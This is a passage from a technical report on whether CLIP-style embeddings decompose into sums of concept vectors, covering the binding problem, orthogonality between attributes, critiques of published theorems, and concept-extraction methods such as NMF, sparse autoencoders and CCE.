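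Even if the hypothesis is true, the embeddings alone may not reveal the groups. Fel and colleagues proved that the same Minkowski sum can generally come from different sets of shapes. A regular hexagon is the sum of two triangles pointing in opposite directions, but also of three line segments. The same embeddings could therefore come from two attributes with three concepts each or from three attributes with two concepts each. Fel and colleagues suggest using attention weights and earlier layers to decide between them. Stein and colleagues' definition avoids the problem by taking the attributes as given.

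### Inputs that do not fit the rule

An orange-red object falls between the concepts red and orange. Suppose red has the vector (1, 0), orange has (0.6, 0.8), and the object's embedding is halfway between them at (0.8, 0.4). Either concept alone fits best with a coefficient of 0.8 and leaves a residual of 0.4, while the convex mixture 0.5 red + 0.5 orange fits exactly. Adding "orange-red" as another color would preserve the rule of one color per object, but a continuous range of shades would need many such additions.

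Mixtures are less suitable for an object that has two separate colors. A ball with red and yellow stripes and a plain orange ball might both be 0.5 red + 0.5 yellow. If the two color vectors are exact opposites, as red and blue are in the running example, an equal mixture is zero, so the colors disappear from the sum. It is better to replace color with several yes-or-no attributes, such as "contains red" and "contains blue". Each attribute's values are then mutually exclusive again, though "does not contain blue" needs its own vector.

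Some attributes do not apply to every input. A picture of an empty sky has no shape to name, but the definition requires one. When the vectors are centered, leaving out the shape term represents the average of all the shapes in the dataset, because that average corresponds to a contribution of zero. Adding "no shape" as a value of the attribute gives these inputs their own mean, which distinguishes having no shape from having the average shape.

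### Two scenes with the same concepts

Scenes with two objects, which the attribute rule excludes, raise the more serious problem of matching properties to objects, known as the binding problem. "Red cube and blue sphere" and "blue cube and red sphere" both contain the concepts {red, blue, cube, sphere}, so a plain sum of the four vectors is the same for both. Free coefficients could differ between two pictures, for example because one object is larger, but they would not show which color goes with which shape.

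*Formalizing the Binding Problem* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes the binding problem with two lists of ones and zeros. The feature code records which concepts are present, and the object code records which combinations of those concepts are present.

| Scene | Feature code: red, blue, cube, sphere | Object code: red cube, red sphere, blue cube, blue sphere |
|---|---|---|
| Red cube and blue sphere | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1, 0, 0, 1 |
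| Blue cube and red sphere | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0, 1, 1, 0 |

The object code determines the feature code, but not the reverse. If the two scenes are equally common, someone who knows only the feature code still lacks one bit of information about the object code. Huang and colleagues define the binding information in an embedding as the amount of information it carries about the object code.

The additive model also limits how well captions of single objects can match such a scene. Let s be the dot product of a caption's embedding with the embedding of a picture. If the caption embeddings are exact sums of ideal words, then

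s(red cube) + s(blue sphere) = s(red sphere) + s(blue cube),

since both sides contain the same ideal words. The picture therefore can't score higher with both true captions than with both false ones. This agrees with a theorem by Trager and colleagues: the exact additive form requires the model to treat color and shape as statistically independent once the picture is known. In a picture of a red cube and a blue sphere they are not independent, because knowing that a caption says "red" should make "cube" more likely.

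### Does CLIP tell the scenes apart?

Early evidence suggested that CLIP's embeddings do not encode which color belongs to which object. *Does CLIP Bind Concepts?* (Lewis, Nayak et al., 2022) tested CLIP on rendered pictures, each paired with five labels, one of them correct. When the picture showed a single object, CLIP chose the correct label 92.4% of the time on the paper's generalization set. With two objects, such as a red cube and a yellow sphere, the wrong labels included "red sphere" and "yellow cube", and accuracy fell to 31.4%. Random guessing would give 20%. A model that detected only which colors and shapes were present could rule out two of the five labels and would be right a third of the time, close to CLIP's result.

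Koishigarina, Uselis and Oh (2025), in *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally*, tested the exact swap by having CLIP choose between "red cube and blue sphere" and "blue cube and red sphere" for a picture that matched one of them. Its accuracy on three sets of rendered scenes was between 0.50 and 0.58, where guessing gives 0.50.

They then examined the image and text embeddings separately. For each shape, they trained a linear probe to predict the color of the object with that shape from eight options, and tested it on color-shape pairs absent from training. On CLEVR scenes with two objects, accuracy was 0.96 for images and 1.00 for text. If an embedding were exactly the sum of its four concepts, the probe could narrow the answer to the two colors present but could only choose between them at chance, so CLIP's embeddings must contain information about which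 color belongs to which shape.

The difficulty arises because the image and text encoders represent this information differently. Koishigarina and colleagues trained a single matrix to transform the text embeddings, using swapped captions as wrong answers and leaving CLIP unchanged. Accuracy on the swap rose to between 0.94 and 0.97. The gain was smaller on real photographs, where accuracy on swapped captions in the SugarCrepe benchmark rose from 0.62 to 0.74.

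Binding information, such as which color belongs to which object, can be a small part of the embedding. *Birds of a Feather Flock Together* (2026) reports that text encoders like CLIP's embed a phrase as approximately the sum of its words' embeddings. Two captions with swapped colors should therefore have very similar embeddings, but a probe can tell them apart. So a decomposition can have a small residual and still leave out the binding information.

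Koishigarina and colleagues found that the accuracy of the image probes fell from about 0.9 in scenes with two objects to about 0.6 in scenes with many. Huang and colleagues measured binding information in several vision transformers, using scenes in which objects shared features or partly hid one another. The patch vectors together contained nearly all of this information, but the single vector that summarizes the image contained less than half, so a decomposition of the summary vector cannot recover the rest.

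### Objects as the units of the sum

To find where the binding information is, Uselis, Koishigarina and Oh (2026), in *How can embedding models bind concepts?*, averaged CLIP's embeddings of two-object scenes to get a vector for each concept, such as "red", and another for each whole object, such as "red cube". For rendered pictures of animals, sums of concept vectors explained 30% of the variation between image embeddings, and sums of object vectors explained 75%. When they computed separate averages for each position in the scene, concept vectors explained 71% and object vectors 84%. Position can itself provide some binding, because a color and a shape in the same place belong to the same object.

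They then subtracted the concept vectors from each image embedding and trained probes on the remainder. Accuracy fell from 0.94 to 0.05 for recognizing concepts, but only from 0.96 to 0.85 for recognizing whole objects. Subtracting the object vectors instead reduced both accuracies almost to zero. A sum of concept vectors therefore leaves out most of the binding information.

One could fix the decomposition by making objects its units. The scene would then be R({red, cube}) + R({blue, sphere}), with one color and one shape in each object. But unless a rule can build the object vectors from the concept vectors, every combination needs its own vector, and the earlier example requires 1,000 vectors instead of 30.

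CLIP does not appear to have a simple rule of this kind. Uselis and colleagues trained small networks to predict CLIP's scene embeddings from lists of the concepts in each object. For scenes made of new combinations, probes could usually recognize the right concepts in the predicted image embeddings, but their accuracy in recognizing whole objects never exceeded 20%.

In *Is CLIP ideal?*, Kang, Song and colleagues (2025) claim to prove that the failure is unavoidable because no space that compares single image and text vectors by cosine similarity can represent both basic content and binding. Their proof first derives that a scene's embedding must be the sum of its objects' embeddings. They start from the condition that concepts in a picture score higher than absent ones, but replace it with the much stricter requirement that the embedding maximize one particular combination of scores. Many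 embeddings meet the original condition without reaching that maximum, so the proof does not rule them out.

Uselis and colleagues also give evidence against the claim. They trained two-encoder models like CLIP on artificial scenes and tested them on scenes made entirely of new objects. With 125,000 possible objects, the models' accuracy at telling the true objects from swapped ones rose from below chance to nearly perfect as the share of objects seen in training rose from 30% to 40%. The models also recognized individual concepts reliably. They worked with symbolic descriptions of scenes, but the researchers report similar findings for encoders trained on pixels.

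The embeddings of the successful models fit a formula that adds products of concept vectors to the usual sum. Products can distinguish scenes that have the same sum. For example, if single numbers stand in for the vectors, with 3 for red, 1 for blue, 4 for cube and 1 for sphere, the sum is 9 both for a red cube and blue sphere and for a blue cube and red sphere. Multiplying within each object and then adding gives 3×4 + 1×1 = 13 for the first scene and 1×4 + 3×1 = 7 for the second. The formula keeps the advantage of attributes, because it needs vectors only for individual concepts and not for every combination, but the embedding is no longer a weighted sum of those vectors.

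## Orthogonality between attributes

Grouping concepts into attributes determines which concepts can appear in the same sum, but not how the vectors of different attributes should be arranged. If every color vector is orthogonal to every shape vector, changing the color part of an embedding does not change its shape part. Stein and colleagues found that averaged concept vectors come close to this arrangement, and argued that concepts need it to combine.

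### What the averages look like

Stein and colleagues computed centered mean vectors for three small labeled datasets: rendered objects in three colors and three shapes, photos of birds in three colors and three sizes, and statements about three topics, each true or false. In all three, vectors from different attributes were roughly orthogonal, while vectors from the same attribute were not. The orthogonal pairs were also the pairs of concepts that can be combined, such as red and sphere. Stein and colleagues therefore built orthogonality between attributes into an algorithm for learning concept vectors.

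The part of this observation about vectors from the same attribute follows from centering. If an attribute's concepts are equally common, its centered vectors sum to zero, so the dot product of that sum with itself is also zero:

0 = Σ ‖R(c)‖² + Σ R(c) · R(c′).

The second sum runs over all ordered pairs of different concepts. Since the first sum is positive, the dot products in the second must be negative on average. For n vectors of equal length, the average cosine similarity between pairs is −1/(n − 1), whatever the network has learned. This is −1 for "true" and "false", −0.5 for three colors, and about −0.02 for 50 colors.

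The arithmetic does not force different attributes to be orthogonal, so observing that they are could be informative. However, this orthogonality depends on balanced data. Suppose color and shape have orthogonal vectors, (1, 0) for red and (0, 1) for sphere, with blue and cube as their opposites. If 40% of the objects are red spheres, 40% are blue cubes, and the other two combinations make up 10% each, the mean embedding is (1, 0.6) for red objects and (0.6, 1) for spheres. The cosine similarity of these means is 0.88, even though the network represents color and shape along orthogonal directions.

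### Theorem 3.1

Stein and colleagues describe their Theorem 3.1 as a proof that these properties are necessary for concepts to combine. It concerns two attributes with l and l′ concepts. They assume that each combination, such as "red sphere", has a vector of d coordinates drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The vector for a single concept is the centered average over the combinations that contain it. They conclude that, with high probability when d is large:

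- each attribute contains at least two concepts whose vectors are not orthogonal, and
- every concept in one attribute is approximately orthogonal to every concept in the other.

The problem is the assumption that the vectors are independent. If they are, the vector for red spheres has no more in common with the vector for red cubes than with the one for blue cubes, so the theorem implies orthogonality even in embeddings with no compositional structure. The calculations below, which test this theorem and two related results, are original to this report.

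The combinations form a table with a row for each color and a column for each shape. The row effect for red is the mean of the red row minus the mean of the whole table, and the column effect for sphere is the mean of the sphere column minus the table mean. Their dot product expands into four terms, each a dot product of two means. A random vector has an expected dot product of d with itself and 0 with any other, so only vectors that appear in both means contribute to a term's expected value.

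| Term | Expected value |
|---|---|
| Row mean · column mean | d/ll′ |
| − Row mean · table mean | −d/ll′ |
| − Table mean · column mean | −d/ll′ |
| + Table mean · table mean | d/ll′ |

The total is

d(1/ll′ − 1/ll′ − 1/ll′ + 1/ll′) = 0.

In the first term, for example, the row and the column share only the red-sphere vector, which has weight 1/l′ in one mean and 1/l in the other. The actual cosine similarity varies around zero by about 1/√d, or 0.04 in 512 dimensions, so chance alone produces near-orthogonality.

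*Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, by Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues, raises the same objection to two well-known papers on how language models represent concepts. One of those papers reported that related categories form regular shapes called simplices, and that certain concept directions are orthogonal. Golechha and colleagues also obtained simplices from randomly assembled categories. They found the same geometry in a language model's untrained output vectors after rescaling the space so that the vectors varied equally in every direction.

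Nor is orthogonality necessary for concepts to combine. Let R(red) be (1, 0) and R(sphere) be (1, 1), with blue and cube as their opposites, and let each embedding be the plain sum of its two concepts:

| Input | Embedding |
|---|---|
| Red sphere | (2, 1) |
| Red cube | (0, −1) |
| Blue sphere | (0, 1) |
| Blue cube | (−2, −1) |

Averaging these embeddings gives back the same four concept vectors, and each embedding is exactly the sum of the vectors for the concepts present in it, with coefficients of 1. The embeddings satisfy the definition of a concept-based decomposition even though red and sphere have a cosine similarity of 0.71.

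### How much of a combination the sum recovers

In Corollary B.4, Stein and colleagues conclude that, under the same assumptions, the vector for a combination of two concepts is approximately a weighted sum of their vectors. They show that the combined vector has a clearly positive cosine similarity with both, argue that it is uncorrelated with the other concepts, and then treat the two concept vectors as a basis for it.

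A positive similarity is not enough for a close approximation. After centering, the ll′ combination vectors can vary in ll′ − 1 independent ways. The color effects account for l − 1 of these and the shape effects for l′ − 1. When the vectors are independent, each way carries the same expected share of the variance, so color and shape together explain

(l + l′ − 2) / (ll′ − 1).

The weighted sum is the projection of the combination's vector onto the plane of its two concepts, and this projection exists however far the vector lies from the plane. With three colors and three shapes, the projection accounts for 4/8, or 50%, of the vector's squared length. With ten of each, it accounts for 18/99, or 18%, which leaves a residual about 90% as long as the vector.

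The argument about the other concepts also has a gap, because it treats the mean of all the combination vectors as zero, but the mean of nine independent vectors is about a third as long as each of them. With the actual mean, a centered red-sphere vector has an expected similarity of about 0.5 with both red and sphere, and about −0.25 with each of the other two colors. The corollary also uses the cosine similarities as the coefficients, although the best coefficients in this setting are 1.

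### Does the sum rank combinations correctly?

In Theorem B.5, which does not use random vectors, Stein and colleagues assume that the concept vectors have length 1, that the two attributes are exactly orthogonal, and that each vector ranks inputs perfectly (for example, every red input has a higher red score than any non-red input). They conclude that the sum of the vectors for red and sphere ranks every red sphere above every other input.

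Because the vectors are orthogonal, the score for the sum is the two separate scores added together and divided by √2. The proof compares a red sphere with an input that is not a red sphere, and assumes the red sphere scores higher for both concepts. This is true if the second input is neither red nor a sphere, but it can fail if the input is a blue sphere, because the assumptions allow a blue sphere to have a much higher sphere score than the red one.

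| Input | Red score | Sphere score | Score for the sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red sphere | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.71 |
| Blue sphere | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.92 |

These scores satisfy every assumption. The red sphere has the higher red score, and since both inputs are spheres, the theorem places no condition on their sphere scores. The embeddings (0.5, 0.5, 0.71) and (0.4, 0.9, 0.17) produce these scores, up to rounding, when red and sphere are the first two coordinate axes. But the blue sphere has the higher sum, so the theorem is false as stated.

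The conclusion would hold if a concept's score took one fixed value whenever the concept was present and a lower fixed value whenever it was absent. Uselis and colleagues, in their paper on compositional generalization, studied a pattern of this kind for dot products and proved that k attributes with n concepts each then need at least 1 + k(n − 1) dimensions, which is 28 for three attributes with ten concepts each. Even with such scores, Theorem B.5 would show only that the sum detects red spheres well. It would not show that the mean embedding of red spheres equals a weighted sum of R(red) and R(sphere), as the definition of compositional concept vectors requires.

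### Deriving orthogonality from generalization

Uselis and colleagues have a stronger argument, because they start from what classifiers can do with the embeddings. They consider classifiers trained on some combinations of concepts and set three requirements, which they call desiderata:

- **Divisibility:** the classifiers divide the embedding space so that every combination has a region of its own.
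- **Transferability:** classifiers trained on any valid set of combinations recognize every concept in all combinations, including unseen ones.
- **Stability:** the probabilities the classifiers assign to an input are the same whichever valid set they were trained on.

Their Proposition 1 applies to k attributes with two concepts each. A valid training set can be any 2ᵏ⁻¹ + 1 combinations, just over half of the total, or an anchor combination plus the k combinations that differ from it in a single concept. If linear classifiers trained by gradient descent on the logistic loss meet all three requirements, then each embedding must be a sum of one vector per attribute, and the displacements caused by changing different attributes must be orthogonal.

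With two colors and two shapes, the four embeddings must therefore form a rectangle. The embeddings (2, 1), (0, −1), (0, 1) and (−2, −1) from the earlier example form a slanted parallelogram instead, so the boundary between red and blue depends on which three are used for training. If the blue sphere at (0, 1) is missing, the only blue example is the blue cube at (−2, −1), and the closest red example is the red cube at (0, −1). Gradient descent puts the boundary halfway between them, where the first coordinate is −1, which leaves the blue sphere on the red side. If the red sphere is missing instead, the boundary has a different slope and the classifier labels the red sphere correctly. On a rectangle such as (±1, ±1), every set of three gives the same correct boundary.

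Independent random vectors, which satisfy Theorem 3.1, fail this test completely. If four long random vectors represent the same combinations, the red sphere's vector is nearly orthogonal to the other three. It therefore gives classifiers trained on those three no evidence about its color or shape, and they predict the more common training values, blue and cube. Both predictions are wrong, and the same happens whichever combination is left out of training.

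### How the proof works

The proof relies on a known result about gradient descent. When a linear boundary can separate two classes, training on the logistic loss turns the classifier toward the boundary with the widest margin. To find that boundary, take the shortest segment between the two classes, counting all mixtures of a class's points as part of the class, and cut it in half at a right angle. For two colors and two shapes, the argument of Uselis and colleagues then runs as follows:

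1. Train on a blue cube (the anchor), a red cube and a blue sphere. The red cube is the only red example, so it lies exactly on the red edge of the margin.
2. With other anchors, each combination in turn becomes the only example of its color. Stability requires the same color boundary every time, so all red embeddings lie on one edge of the margin and all blue ones on the other. Changing the shape therefore never changes the color score.
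3. The shortest segment from the red cube might end at a mixture of the blue cube and the blue sphere. Comparing this training set with the one anchored at the red cube shows that the blue sphere's share of the mixture must be zero. The segment joins two inputs that differ only in color.
4. The length and direction of this segment depend only on the color classifier, which is the same for every training set. Going from blue to red is therefore the same displacement for cubes and spheres, which makes the embeddings additive.
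5. The displacement from cube to sphere leaves the color score unchanged, so it is orthogonal to the color classifier's weights. Those weights point along the displacement from blue to red, so the two displacements are orthogonal.

Uselis and colleagues also prove the converse, that gradient descent finds correct and stable classifiers from any valid training set if the attributes are two-valued, the embeddings are additive and the displacements are orthogonal. A set of more than half the combinations must contain, for each attribute, two inputs that differ only in that attribute. The segment between them is the shortest between the two classes, because every segment between the classes has the same component along that attribute's displacement, and any other component is perpendicular to it and adds length.

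### What the proposition assumes

The proof covers only attributes with two values. For attributes with more values, Uselis and colleagues adopt the natural extension, in which every difference between two colors is orthogonal to every difference between two shapes. They then look for this pattern in real models.

Linear classifiers are a reasonable assumption for CLIP, which compares images with fixed text vectors. Stability is a stronger assumption, and the result fails without it. Uselis and colleagues constructed embeddings that linear classifiers classify without error, although sums of concept vectors fit them poorly, with R² as low as 0.32. Real classifiers trained on different data rarely agree exactly, and Uselis and colleagues call stability an idealization. The proof also applies stability to a classifier rescaled so that points on the edges of the margin score exactly 1 and −1.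 Ordinary gradient descent keeps increasing the weights on separable data, so every probability drifts toward 0 or 1 and agreement between classifiers trained on different data becomes less informative.

The proposition's setting also differs from how people train models. The proposition fixes the image encoder and retrains the classifiers on many possible datasets, whereas a model like CLIP learns its encoder once from a single dataset.

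### Angles in existing models

Uselis and colleagues measured the angles in models from the CLIP and DINO families and from SigLIP, which resembles CLIP. They used three datasets, which contain rendered animals, simple two-dimensional shapes, and camera images of small objects. Each dataset includes every combination of its labeled attributes, so the imbalance described earlier doesn't arise. For each value of each attribute, they averaged the embeddings, subtracted the attribute's mean, and scaled the result to length 1. They then averaged the absolute cosine similarities. The last row of the table is a calculated baseline.

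| Vectors compared | Average absolute cosine similarity |
|---|---|
| Same attribute, trained models | about 0.53–0.55 |
| Different attributes, trained models | about 0.09–0.12 |
| Different attributes, untrained encoder | 0.32 |
| Random directions in 768 dimensions | 0.03 |

The gap between the first two rows is partly a result of centering. Object size in the camera images has only two values, so its similarity is exactly 1 in any network. Five of the other attributes have three values, which give a similarity of 0.5 if their vectors have equal lengths and are separated by equal angles. Positions with ten values would give only 0.11 if their vectors were spread out evenly. Uselis and colleagues found that the vectors for ordered properties like position often lie close to a single line or curve. This also raises the similarity, but unlike the effect of centering, it reflects how the network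 represents the property.

When attributes have many values, the gap between similarity within an attribute and similarity across attributes almost disappears. On 3,243 images labeled with one of 80 adjectives and one of 80 nouns, a CLIP model had an average similarity of 0.10 between nouns, 0.14 between adjectives and 0.07 between an adjective and a noun. An untrained encoder had an average of 0.49 both within and across the two attributes.

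The comparison with the untrained encoder is more informative, because centering affects both networks equally. Training evidently brings attributes closer to right angles, but it may do so simply by spreading embeddings over more directions. Random vectors would have an average similarity of 0.32 in six or seven dimensions, and of 0.09 to 0.12 in roughly 45 to 80. An untrained network whose embeddings vary along only a few directions would therefore produce large similarities between any two averages. Repeating the measurement on the trained networks with shuffled labels would show how much of the improvement is specific to real concepts.

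Uselis and colleagues also optimized embeddings from scratch with standard classification losses. Similarity between attributes was lower than similarity within them, and it fell as the number of attributes increased. Orthogonality can thus emerge without explicit pressure to generalize to new combinations.

### Reading a concept without right angles

A linear probe can read a concept perfectly even when the concept vectors are not orthogonal. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) distinguishes the vector that represents a concept in the embedding from the probe vector that reads it out. An accurate probe for a concept such as red must be nearly orthogonal to the vectors that represent other concepts, but those vectors can be close to one another.

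In the slanted example, R(red) is (1, 0) and R(sphere) is (1, 1). The probe (1, −1) gives 1 for both red inputs and −1 for both blue ones. The concept score uses R(red) as the probe, so it gives the red cube at (0, −1) and the blue sphere at (0, 1) the same red score, 0. Orthogonality between attributes therefore matters more for concept scores than for probes trained separately.

Small departures from orthogonality can also add up. To guarantee that a reading is accurate to within ε when an input contains k concepts, Garg and colleagues keep the interference from each concept below ε/k. In an input with seven concepts, unit vectors, coefficients of 1 and pairwise similarities of ±0.1, the other six concepts could shift the reading of one concept by 0.6 if their effects all had the same sign.

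### Orthogonality and positive coefficients

When the vectors for the present concepts are orthogonal, the least-squares coefficient of each concept no longer depends on the others:

λ(c) = z · R(c) / ‖R(c)‖².

The coefficient then has the same sign as the concept score, and setting the negative coefficients to zero gives the best non-negative fit. Neither is true in general, as the earlier example with the vectors (4, 0) and (1, 1) showed.

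Orthogonality does not guarantee positive coefficients, however. The input labeled red sphere at (−0.2, 0.6) had a red coefficient of −0.2 even though the vectors for red and sphere were at right angles. Averages can hide such cases. If R(red) is the centered mean of all red inputs, the formula gives an average red coefficient of exactly 1 over those inputs, because their average embedding is R(red). Random vectors would give the same average, so it is not evidence of a good fit.

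Positive coefficients come from the additive structure of the embeddings. If every embedding is exactly the dataset mean plus one centered vector per attribute, all the coefficients can be 1, whether or not the attributes are orthogonal.

Orthogonality between attributes prevents one attribute from substituting for another. If every color vector is orthogonal to every shape vector, a sum of colors has no component along any shape, so no mixture of red and blue can produce the "sphere" part of the embedding. In the earlier example, red and blue could add up to a red sphere because the vectors were skewed, with a cosine similarity of 0.8 between red and sphere.

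## Learning the concept vectors from data

Averaging embeddings, as in the previous section, requires a label for every color and every shape. When labels are missing or incomplete, an algorithm can learn the concept vectors and the coefficients together. Let the rows of a matrix E be the embeddings, the rows of Λ their coefficients, and the rows of R the concept vectors. The algorithm searches for Λ and R that make ΛR as close as possible to E.

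Rocchi and colleagues show that many well-known methods solve this same problem and differ only in the constraints they place on Λ and R. K-means, for example, gives each input a single coefficient of 1 and sets the rest to zero. The simplest methods below enforce only the non-negative coefficients in Stein and colleagues' definition, while later ones add groups of concepts or labels.

### Non-negative matrix factorization

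Non-negative matrix factorization (NMF) allows no negative numbers in Λ or R. *CRAFT* (Fel, Picard and colleagues, 2023) uses it to explain image classifiers one class at a time. It collects the images the network assigns to a class, cuts them into crops, and factorizes the crops' embeddings. For the class "chain saw", the concepts appeared to include the engine, the blade, jeans and tree trunks. To decompose a new image, CRAFT keeps the concept vectors fixed and finds the coefficients by non-negative least squares.

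CRAFT selects images by the network's prediction rather than the true label, so that the concepts also cover the network's mistakes. For example, one network classified a photo of an astronaut on the Moon as a shovel. The two concepts that most influenced this prediction were dirt and ski pants, which often appear in pictures of people shoveling.

If a concept seems to mix several things, CRAFT takes the crops that contain it and factorizes their embeddings from an earlier layer. This can split the concept into parts that the later layer has merged.

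Non-negative concept vectors prevent the cancellation that made non-negative coefficients uninformative for centered colors. Adding a concept never lowers a coordinate, so a sum with positive coefficients cannot be zero. This rules out descriptions such as 10.9 red + 10 blue, in which two large contributions cancel.

However, NMF only works on embeddings without negative numbers, such as the output of a ReLU layer, so it cannot use centered embeddings. In addition, no two of its concept vectors can be more than 90 degrees apart.

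### Semi-non-negative factorization

Semi-NMF keeps the coefficients non-negative but lets the concept vectors have coordinates of either sign. Parekh, Khayatan and colleagues (2024), in *A Concept-Based Explainability Framework for Large Multimodal Models*, used it on a model that writes captions for images. They took the model's internal vector at the point where it produced a chosen word, such as "dog", and collected these vectors from many images. The vectors contain negative numbers, so NMF does not apply. Their method minimizes

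‖E − ΛR‖² + α Σ λ, with every λ ≥ 0 and every concept vector at most length 1.

The second term penalizes the total size of the coefficients. Without the limit on length, the method could avoid the penalty by making the vectors longer and the coefficients smaller.

With 20 concepts for "dog", semi-NMF found separate vectors for black dogs, brown dogs, long hair, puppies and hot dogs. To name a vector, Parekh and colleagues passed it through the language model's output layer and took the most probable words. They then used a CLIP-based score to measure how well the words for a test image's most active concept matched the image. For "dog", these words scored 0.61, random words 0.52 and human captions 0.78. A much simpler dictionary, made of the longest vectors in the collection, scored 0.55 for "dog", but for "bus" it scored 0.67 and semi-NMF 0.63.

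The simple dictionary's concepts were more repetitive than semi-NMF's. On average, two of its "dog" concepts shared 37% of their words, compared with 9% for semi-NMF and 50% for k-means. PCA's concepts shared almost none, but their words matched the images poorly.

When the concept vectors can have negative entries, they can cancel each other again. If k + 1 vectors sum to zero and span k dimensions, their non-negative combinations fill that whole k-dimensional space. Without the penalty, semi-NMF with 21 vectors can therefore fit any embeddings at least as well as PCA with 20. One extra vector is enough to offset the non-negativity constraint, so the sums stay selective mainly because of the penalty.

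Researchers have since applied semi-NMF to neurons inside language models, where each concept vector describes a group of neurons that fire together. Factorizing those vectors again revealed a hierarchy, with individual days of the week grouped under broader concepts of time.

### Sparse autoencoders

The factorizations above find each input's coefficients by solving an optimization problem, whereas a sparse autoencoder computes them with a fixed formula. Its encoder multiplies the embedding by a matrix, adds a constant to each result, and usually applies a ReLU. Its decoder multiplies each coefficient by its concept vector and adds up the results. Training adjusts the encoder and decoder to reduce the residual while holding most coefficients at zero, either with a penalty or by keeping only the k largest.

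Suppose the dictionary contains the four vectors from the running example, (1, 0) for red, (−1, 0) for blue, (0, 1) for sphere and (0, −1) for cube. Let the encoder take the dot product of the embedding with each vector and subtract 0.1. For the red sphere at (0.9, 0.6), this gives:

| Concept | Dot product | After subtracting 0.1 | Coefficient after ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
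| Blue | −0.9 | −1.0 | 0 |
| Sphere | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Cube | −0.6 | −0.7 | 0 |

The decoder returns (0.8, 0.5), which leaves a residual of length 0.14. Non-negative least squares would have given coefficients of 0.9 and 0.6, with no residual. The autoencoder is less accurate but fast enough to make dictionaries with tens of thousands of vectors practical.

Blue's activation is zero here only because its vector is opposite to red's. In the earlier three-color example, the embedding at (−2, 1) would activate both green and blue, because training doesn't restrict the autoencoder to one color per object.

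### Compositional Concept Extraction

Stein and colleagues designed Compositional Concept Extraction (CCE) to find attributes without labels. The user chooses the number of attributes M, the number of concepts per attribute K, and the number of dimensions S for each attribute. CCE then works as follows:

1. Start with a random subspace of S dimensions and K initial concept vectors. A matrix P, whose columns have length 1 and are at right angles, describes the subspace. Multiplying an embedding by P gives its S coordinates there.
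2. Assign each embedding to a concept. With these assignments fixed, change P slightly so that the groups become more distinct.
3. Cluster the embeddings again within the new subspace, using a version of k-means that compares directions. The cluster centers become the new concept vectors.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the result settles, then add the K vectors to the dictionary.
5. Subtract from every embedding the part that lies in the subspace. In matrix form, E becomes E − EPPᵀ.
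6. Return to step 1 with what remains, until there are M attributes.

Step 2 uses the silhouette score to measure how distinct the groups are. An embedding's score is (b − a) divided by the larger of a and b, where a is its average distance to the rest of its own group and b is its average distance to the nearest other group. The score is 1 when the members of a group coincide and the other groups are elsewhere.

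The four points that PCA could not resolve show why this helps. Red spheres are at (1, 1), red cubes at (1, −1), blue spheres at (−1, 1) and blue cubes at (−1, −1). Projected onto the horizontal axis, the two red points coincide and so do the two blue points, so the average silhouette score is 1. Projected onto a diagonal, the points fall at 1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41, and no division into two groups scores above 0.38. CCE therefore selects an axis over a diagonal, whereas PCA ranks them equally. If CCE finds color first, step 5 leaves only the vertical coordinate, and the next round finds shape.

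Maximizing the silhouette score alone can produce meaningless groups. The bird dataset has fewer photos (261) than a CLIP embedding has dimensions, so some direction will perfectly separate almost any grouping of them. Stein and colleagues therefore add a second term to the objective, which rewards alignment between each cluster center, converted back to the full space, and the average of that cluster's full embeddings. On CLEVR, removing this term lowered the average cosine similarity between the learned vectors and the labeled averages from 0.99 to 0.78.

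### What the algorithm enforces

CCE builds in orthogonality between attributes by removing each subspace from the embeddings before learning the next. The pseudocode starts each new subspace at random, so it could still contain part of a removed direction. The second term in the objective discourages this, because the averages of the reduced embeddings contain nothing from the removed subspace.

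Clustering also gives each input exactly one concept per attribute. But CCE does not fit the weighted sum in the definition, so it does not guarantee positive coefficients or a small residual. Positive coefficients are likely, because an embedding usually points toward the center of its own cluster, but an outlier can be more than 90 degrees from that center. The residual contains the variation within each cluster and anything outside the M subspaces.

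Removing a subspace can also destroy information if the true attributes are not orthogonal. The slanted example from the previous section had the vectors (1, 0) for red and (1, 1) for sphere, with blue and cube as their opposites. The second coordinate separates spheres from cubes perfectly, so CCE might find shape there and remove it:

| Input | Embedding | After removing the second coordinate |
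|---|---|---|
| Red sphere | (2, 1) | (2, 0) |
| Red cube | (0, −1) | (0, 0) |
| Blue sphere | (0, 1) | (0, 0) |
| Blue cube | (−2, −1) | (−2, 0) |

The red cube and the blue sphere now coincide, so no later round can recover color. The original embeddings were exact sums of their concept vectors, so the failure comes from the orthogonality constraint.

### How well it recovers labeled concepts

Stein and colleagues compared the learned vectors with averages over labeled data. The table gives the average cosine similarity between the two on their three small datasets. "Dictionary learning" is a method that fits sparse sums without attributes.

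| Method | Rendered objects | Birds | True and false statements |
|---|---|---|---|
| CCE | 0.992 | 0.770 | 0.804 |
| K-means | 0.728 | 0.719 | 0.648 |
| Semi-NMF | 0.732 | 0.696 | 0.673 |
| Dictionary learning | 0.745 | 0.661 | 0.686 |
| PCA | 0.580 | 0.503 | 0.459 |

CCE is clearly best on the rendered objects, which closely match its assumptions, but its lead over k-means on the birds is much smaller. The number of attributes need not be exact, since the run on rendered objects used three although the data had only two labeled attributes. Balanced data matters more. As Stein and colleagues removed more of the red objects, the learned red vector moved further from the true one.

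They also trained classifiers on the concept scores from four larger datasets. CCE had the highest accuracy on three of them, by 0.4 to 0.7 percentage points. According to the paper's text, CCE eventually beats every unsupervised method on all four, but in its reported results for news articles, semi-NMF reaches 62.2% and CCE 61.7%. CCE is also slow. It took two hours on about 10,000 skin images, while dictionary learning took six minutes.

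### SLiCC: labels for groups of vectors

SLiCC, which Li and colleagues first called SLiCS, uses labels to decide which concepts can enter each sum. It gives each label several vectors, called atoms, so that "animal" can cover both dogs and birds. Li and colleagues tried 5 to 20 atoms per label. Training alternates between the coefficients and the atoms:

1. For each label, collect the embeddings of all images that have it. Use the main directions of this collection as the starting atoms.
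2. For each image, find the coefficients by non-negative least squares, using only the atoms of labels that apply to the image.
3. Take one atom and the images that use it. Subtract the contributions of all the other atoms from those images, leaving what this atom has to explain.
4. Find the single direction, with one coefficient per image, that best fits these remainders. This is called a rank-one approximation, and a standard calculation, the singular value decomposition, gives it directly.
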